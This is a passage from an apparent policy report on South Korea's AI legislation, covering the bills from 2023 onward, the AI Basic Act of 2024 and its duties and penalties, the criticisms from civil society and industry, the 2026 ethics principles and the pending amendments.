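A bill combining several pending proposals kept the principle. Yang writes that a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved the bill in February 2023, and that it provided for an AI committee under the prime minister and a national plan every three years. The bill then stalled because companies and civil society groups both disliked it. According to Park and colleagues, companies objected to its "stringent" requirements for high-risk AI, and civil society groups objected to its permissive principle.

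The two sides seem to have read the bill very differently. APC says it contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control AI's risks, and no remedies for people harmed. Both descriptions could be roughly right if the bill listed duties but attached no penalties to them. Park and colleagues noted in 2024 that the bill's original text was still not public, which made it hard for anyone outside parliament to judge.

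There is a reasonable case for allowing AI first and regulating it later when users can see the harm. If a translation program makes mistakes, users notice, complain or switch to another, and the state loses little by waiting. The approach works badly when the harm is hidden. A job applicant may never learn that an algorithm rejected her, so she cannot make the complaint that would prompt regulation. If APC is right that the merged bill lacked penalties and remedies, the bill allowed AI without providing for the regulation that was supposed to follow.

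The human rights commission addressed the bill's inconsistency in a July 2023 decision. Park and colleagues cite the decision as an example of the criticism that lawmakers were trying to prevent risks while tolerating them, by preferring to regulate later or leaving out necessary sanctions.

Two more bills in 2023 were stricter. One tightened the duties for high-risk AI but limited the sanctions to civil penalties. The other banned some uses and proposed criminal punishment for developing or using prohibited AI. Although this second bill was built on precaution, it too referred to preferential permission, because the principle had become so familiar to lawmakers.

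### The argument from competitiveness

Companies, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers opposed AI regulation on economic grounds. According to APC, which disagreed with them, they argued that the European Union was regulating because it had fallen behind in AI, and that South Korea had no need to hurry while it was building its own industry. Naver and Kakao were developing very large AI models, and public opinion strongly favoured domestic technology companies. APC adds that the same people had used the same reasoning against rules on privacy and big platforms.

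The claim about Europe's motives is irrelevant, since a rule can be useful whatever led someone to propose it. The worry about domestic companies is more serious. Few countries have their own rivals to the American AI companies, and duties such as testing and record-keeping cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. This concern bears on how heavy the duties should be and whom they should cover, but it does not show that companies should face no penalty at all. The Korean companies that wanted clear liability rules evidently saw some advantage in legislation.

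### Legal scholars on promotion and safety

Park and colleagues think South Korea struggles because it pursues two goals, promoting AI and keeping it safe, without deciding which should give way when they conflict. They trace the growing tension to events such as the Lee Luda case, which changed how the public understood AI, rather than to changes of government. The bills support this diagnosis, especially the one that combined criminal penalties with preferential permission.

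Their advice is less definite. They expect the National Assembly to weigh the costs and merits of each proposal instead of copying a foreign law, and call for "bold initiative and shrewd restraint". They report that some Korean scholars and policymakers take the European AI Act as a model. Others object that labeling types of AI as prohibited or high-risk without enough empirical evidence may lead to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. This objection applies to the November 2021 bill, which sorted AI by field of use, but not to a general right to compensation.

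Yang takes a position between self-regulation and direct control. Yang compares ethics principles to a constitution because they mostly declare values. Yang considers prevention during development the most effective safeguard. Even engineers often cannot tell why a model went wrong, so Yang wants companies to write and follow their own rules first. But Yang also wants the law to make them supervise themselves, for instance through an internal monitoring system or a panel of outside experts. Unlike the checklists, this would not let a company decide whether to have any supervision.

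Yang also wants the law to settle who pays for harm, and proposes widening the Product Liability Act to cover AI software, holding developers liable as professionals and making insurance compulsory. These proposals would meet the demand for redress more directly than most of the bills, and they would not require parliament to predict which uses of AI will prove dangerous. But liability rules help only after someone has suffered harm and knows about it.

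### The civil society draft

During 2023, critics from digital rights groups led by Jinbonet drafted their own AI bill, and on 22 November they discussed it with other activists and experts at a forum funded by APC. They had studied the positions of European civil society groups, data protection authorities and the European Parliament, but recognised that Korean law and society would need some different rules.

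The groups did not expect the sitting National Assembly to debate AI properly before the general election of April 2024. Its unfinished bills, including the merged one, would lapse when the new assembly met, so they planned to take their draft to the new members. They also planned to collect and publicise more cases of harm, to win over a public that was proud of its technology companies.

The groups kept campaigning while parliament prepared a framework law. MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety* reported that four organisations had submitted a joint opinion asking for further measures. MLex's *South Korea AI law proposals lack safety measures, civil society groups warn* covered another joint statement, in which several groups asked for clauses to reduce risks and impose responsibility. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024,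 about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared and then withdrew martial law. The parties did not disagree over the Act, and according to APC only civil society organisations criticised it.

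## The AI Basic Act and the voluntary principles that remain

The AI Basic Act gave South Korea its first enforceable general rules on AI, but it also wrote the voluntary approach into law. It merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About half of the Act's articles concern plans, institutions and support for industry. The disputed rules are in Chapter 4, on ethics and trustworthiness.

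### Binding duties and voluntary provisions

The official contents list from KLRI (2026), the Korea Legislation Research Institute, gives the numbering of the Act as amended in January 2026.

| Article | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The government may publish AI ethics principles | Voluntary |
| 28 | Companies and other bodies may set up their own ethics committees | Voluntary |
| 30 | The state supports testing and certification | Voluntary |
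| 31 | Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI; label generated output | Binding |
| 32 | Manage the risks of models trained with very large computing power | Binding |
| 33 | Check in advance whether a system is high-impact | Binding |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, explain results where possible, protect users, keep human oversight and records | Binding |
| 35 | Assess the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights | "Make efforts" |

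Under the AI Basic Act, an AI system is high-impact only if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and a company supplies it for one of the listed fields. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these fields include health care, hiring, loan assessment, transport, the grading of school pupils, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and decisions by public bodies that affect citizens. A companion chatbot such as Lee Luda 2.0 is in none of them. Its supplier has to tell users that it is generative AI, but if the chatbot made abusive remarks about a minority, this would probably breach no enforceable duty under the Act.

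Article 35 of the Act requires companies only to make an effort to carry out impact assessments, although DataGuidance, a legal information service, described the assessments as compulsory when parliament passed the bill. Companies still have an incentive to carry them out, because state bodies must give preference to high-impact products whose suppliers have done so.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,900), less than a third of what the privacy commission imposed on Scatter Lab. The Science ministry can fine a company directly only if it fails to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, or if it is a large foreign company and appoints no representative in South Korea. For other breaches, such as failing to manage the risks of a recruitment system, the ministry must first investigate and order a correction, and can fine the company only for disobeying the order. The Act's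 prison sentences apply only to people who leak secrets they learned in their duties under the Act.

Companies have had legal duties since January 2026 but have so far risked little by neglecting them. The ministry announced that it would wait at least a year before fining anyone, and in August 2026 the law professor Bang Jeong-mi noted in *AI 시대, 규제의 속도보다 완성도가 관건이다* (2026) that some of the duties were still suspended.

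### The four demands of 2021

The civil society declaration of May 2021 asked for a national supervisor, transparency and participation, control of risks, and redress. The Act partly met the demand for supervision. The Science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a breach, which nobody could do under the 2020 ethics standards. But the ministry is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the companies it supervises.

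The Act went further on transparency than most of the earlier bills, requiring notices to users and labels on generated text, images and sound. It did much less for participation, since no article gives the public, or the people a system will assess, a role in deciding whether and how to use the system.

The Act also partly met the demand for risk assessment and control. Suppliers of high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risks and keep records of what they did, so investigators now have some chance of tracing a fault. But the Act does not ban any use of AI, and it only asks companies to try to assess AI's effects on basic rights, the assessment most relevant to discrimination.

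The AI Basic Act does not provide for redress, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program cannot use it to claim compensation or make anyone reconsider the decision. The Personal Information Protection Act may help her. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Article 37-2 of that law, which lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. These rights may not apply if a manager makes the final choice from the program's ranking, because they cover only fully automated decisions.

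### How much the critics influenced the Act

Parliament passed the Act three and a half years after the declaration, but this is poor evidence that the declaration caused it. There is some better evidence in the Act's text, which defines the "affected person", a category that matters mainly to people worried about applicants, patients and suspects. APC welcomed the definition but criticised the rest of the Act. The high-impact fields also resemble those in the stricter bill of November 2021, which was close to what the civil society groups wanted.

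However, the resemblance could also have come from the European Union's AI Act, which likewise sorts systems by field of use and puts heavier duties on those used in hiring, credit and policing. The critics had studied the European drafts, so a provision that resembles both the European law and their proposals does not show which persuaded the drafters. In the law review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) finds that the Korean Act initially moved towards a European-style framework, and attributes this partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency. A general AI law gives the ministry that obtains it authority over AI, with or without pressure from campaigners.

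Generative AI is the most likely cause of the labelling rules. The groups wrote their declaration 18 months before ChatGPT's release and did not ask for labels on synthetic images or text.

The handling of the bill also suggests that the critics had little bargaining power at the end. It went through only two subcommittee meetings, according to APC, and no lawmaker took up the critics' cause. One member voted against it and three abstained. Parliament also added an exemption for AI used in defence or national security, against the groups' wishes. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) says the result mixes the European model, which stresses basic rights, with the American one, which stresses industry, and gives more weight to industry. The critics probably helped to keep rights on the agenda and may have influenced some definitions,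 but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### The critics' case against the Act

Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights published their assessment in February 2025. In it, Chang and colleagues object that the Act prohibits no AI systems, regulates too few as high-impact, punishes violations too lightly, gives affected people inadequate rights and remedies, and exempts defence and national security. APC adds that developers of general-purpose models do not have to disclose their training data.

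South Korean police have reportedly finished developing and trialling cameras meant to identify and track people and to predict crime. The Act's list of high-impact AI includes the analysis of biometric data, such as faces, for criminal investigations. That entry may not cover a camera that flags "suspicious" movement without identifying anyone, although the entry on decisions by public bodies might. Even if the system counts as high-impact, the Act requires its supplier to manage the risks but does not address whether the police should be predicting crime at all, which only a ban or a separate law on policing would settle.

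The objection about affected people concerns the structure of the Act. According to a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, the Act defines a "user" as a person who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product significantly affects. Most duties apply to the companies that develop AI or supply products made with it, and the notice under Article 31 goes to the user.

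When a hospital buys a program for reading scans, the most natural interpretation of these definitions is that the hospital is the user, because it receives the product, and the patient is the affected person. The supplier must tell the hospital that the program is high-impact AI, but the hospital, as a user, has no duty under the Act to tell the patient. Likewise, an employer that buys a recruitment program has no duty under the Act to tell applicants. Patients and applicants, who have the most to lose, therefore depend on organisations that may prefer not to inform them.

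Article 3 of the Act includes the principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. APC therefore slightly overstates the point when it says the Act contains nothing on their rights. But the Act provides no procedure for demanding the explanation and no penalty for refusing it. Affected people also benefit indirectly when a supplier tests its product properly. The gap in protection is probably wider in recruitment than in hospitals, because hospitals also have duties to patients under medical law, while an applicant has no continuing relationship with the employer.

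The groups raised the point again after President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 promising to support AI development. Five of them issued a joint statement asking for procedures for compensating harm caused by AI, rules on how public authorities use it, and control of military AI, as MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reported.

### Objections from industry

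Companies thought the same law went too far, or at least put duties on the wrong firms. When the Science ministry drafted the enforcement decree in autumn 2025, CCIA (2025), an American tech industry association, asked it to place the transparency duties on the companies that offer AI to the public, not the developers of the underlying models. A developer abroad often cannot see how a Korean firm has modified its model or presented it to customers, so CCIA considered it impractical and unfair to hold the developer responsible for notices and labels.

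This is reasonable for notices, which have to appear in the product itself, but weaker for watermarks, the hidden marks that let software recognise generated content. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, quoted a Korean legal expert who wanted the labelling duty placed on model developers instead, because they have the technical means to add a hidden mark. A bill that the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced in July 2026 would have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones. That seems better, since each company would do what it is able to do.

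*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, praises the Act's ambition in combining a national strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in one statute, but argues that its "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten those strengths. That criticism is hard to accept for the penalties when they are compared with Europe's. The European Union can fine companies up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls Korea's approach to enforcement moderate by comparison.

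The complaint about unclear duties has better support. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. One difficulty is that the ministry's guidelines let a company use a hidden label, but only if it also tells people at least once, in words or speech, that the content is AI-generated. Companies have found that this removes most of the advantage of a hidden label.

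Another difficulty is that high-impact status depends on the phrase "significant impact". Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that people can judge it differently depending on their point of view, and that parliament or the government should define it in a statute or binding decree rather than leave it to ministry notices. A more precise binding rule would address companies' complaints about uncertainty here, so those complaints are not necessarily requests for self-regulation. It would also help applicants and patients who want to know whether the Act covers a system.

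Bang argues more broadly for self-regulation. She writes that most AI companies already test their models by attacking them and watermark the output. In her view, no single law can cover AI well because it is a general-purpose technology whose risks differ between finance, medicine and media. She adds that existing statutes on personal data and consumer protection already deal with many of the problems. She would keep impact assessments as part of self-regulation and add new rules only once evidence has confirmed a risk. She points to Japan and Singapore, which have adapted their existing laws.

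The Lee Luda case supports Bang on personal data but not on discrimination. Waiting for evidence is also a problem when companies decide for themselves whether to collect it, as they do with recruitment software. Her warning about haste is more persuasive. In August 2026, about 20 amendment bills were pending in Parliament. The Act was then seven months old and partly suspended, so Parliament could not yet know which of the Act's duties were working.

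### The ethics principles of August 2026

Article 27 gave the government a statutory basis for new voluntary rules. On 24 August 2026 the government announced national AI ethics principles (the 2026 ethics principles), which succeed the 2020 text. The joint ministries describe them as self-regulatory norms that have no legal force and do not replace any law. Ministries that write guidelines for their own sectors are to build on these principles.

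The principles start from three values: human dignity, the common good of society, and the sustainability of humanity. Sustainability is new at this level, replacing the 2020 principle that technology should keep to its purpose, and covers the environment and the interests of future generations. Seven principles follow: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. As in 2020, the drafters did not rank them and advised resolving conflicts between them through discussion.

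The wording is again cautious in places. Five of the seven principles contain at least one sentence that calls only for effort, including all three sentences on fairness. The sentence on redress is firmer. When something goes wrong, those involved are to establish who is responsible and make sure victims receive practical relief. An accompanying guide calls on suppliers to set up a procedure for victims to request this relief quickly.

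The ministries also define affected people more broadly than the Act does, including those whom AI affects only indirectly or might affect in future. They want these people to know when AI is in use. If organisations that use AI in their work, such as hospitals and employers, harm someone through that use, they should report it and help to supply the information the victim needs. These are close to the protections that the critics had failed to get into the Act. But the government put them in a guide that no court can enforce, and added that the guide should not be read as creating new duties.

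Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that the text declares values the government considers important, and that "there are no sanctions for not following them." Choi argued that industries and companies should write concrete codes of conduct based on how they use AI, because ethical problems vary so much between services. Choi did not conclude that the government should add sanctions.

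A code for recruitment software could be more useful than a national principle on fairness because it could specify, for example, which groups' results to compare and how large a difference should stop a launch. But a company that helps write the code has an interest in choosing thresholds that its product already meets. Outside advisers do not always correct for such interests, as Scatter Lab's checklist showed.

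An unnamed company official told the newspaper that the principles are things AI developers "obviously need to do anyway", and that the industry expects them to have little practical effect. If most companies do need to do these things anyway, the argument that binding versions would burden them is weaker. Proving compliance to a regulator could still be a burden, which is a fair concern for a small developer.

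The government's next step is to produce case-based guidance and, as after the 2020 ethics standards, self-checklists, this time for particular sectors.

### Proposals to amend the Act

Calls to revise the Act began before it took effect. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a growing view that parliament had written it before anyone fully understood how quickly AI would develop or how different industries would use it. In 2020, the ministries had given much the same reason for having no law.

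The amendments adopted so far have mostly promoted AI. The one promulgated on 20 January 2026 gave AI research institutes a legal basis and enlarged the national AI committee, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. From 21 July, the Science minister could also certify that a product uses AI, which gives its supplier advantages in public tenders, as NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) explains. The 2021 strategy had considered a similar preference for products certified as trustworthy, but the new certificate requires only that the product use AI. The same package did, however, widen support for vulnerable groups. In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported the passage of another amendment, which requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data.

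The critics now have a formal role in revising the act. In late March the Science ministry set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning the study group's proposals into draft articles in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026), and the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year. Where the sections disagree sharply, the drafters may write two or more versions of an article. The critics are more involved than they were in 2024, but the ministry will still decide which version to put forward.

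Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. Another would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. A third, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would add AI that assigns work to employees or manages them to the high-impact list, where hiring is now the only employment use. Unless parliament also changes who owes the duties for high-impact AI, they would still apply mainly to the software's supplier, not the employer.

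The proposal closest to the critics' demands is a separate bill on citizens' rights and public services in the age of AI, which Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers introduced on 2 September. It would give everyone the right to have an AI decision explained, to object to it and have someone review it, and to request redress. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). The bill would fill much of the gap the Act left for affected people, at least in fields such as medicine, finance, education and employment.

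On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that, for consistency, the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before making new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made an exception for defence and security, which will get their own law and may lose the complete exemption that critics had opposed. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, noted that members of the current parliament had already introduced 477 bills related to AI. Parliament can still pass Cha's bill, but the decision makes an amendment to the Basic Act the more likely way for rights to explanation and review to become law.
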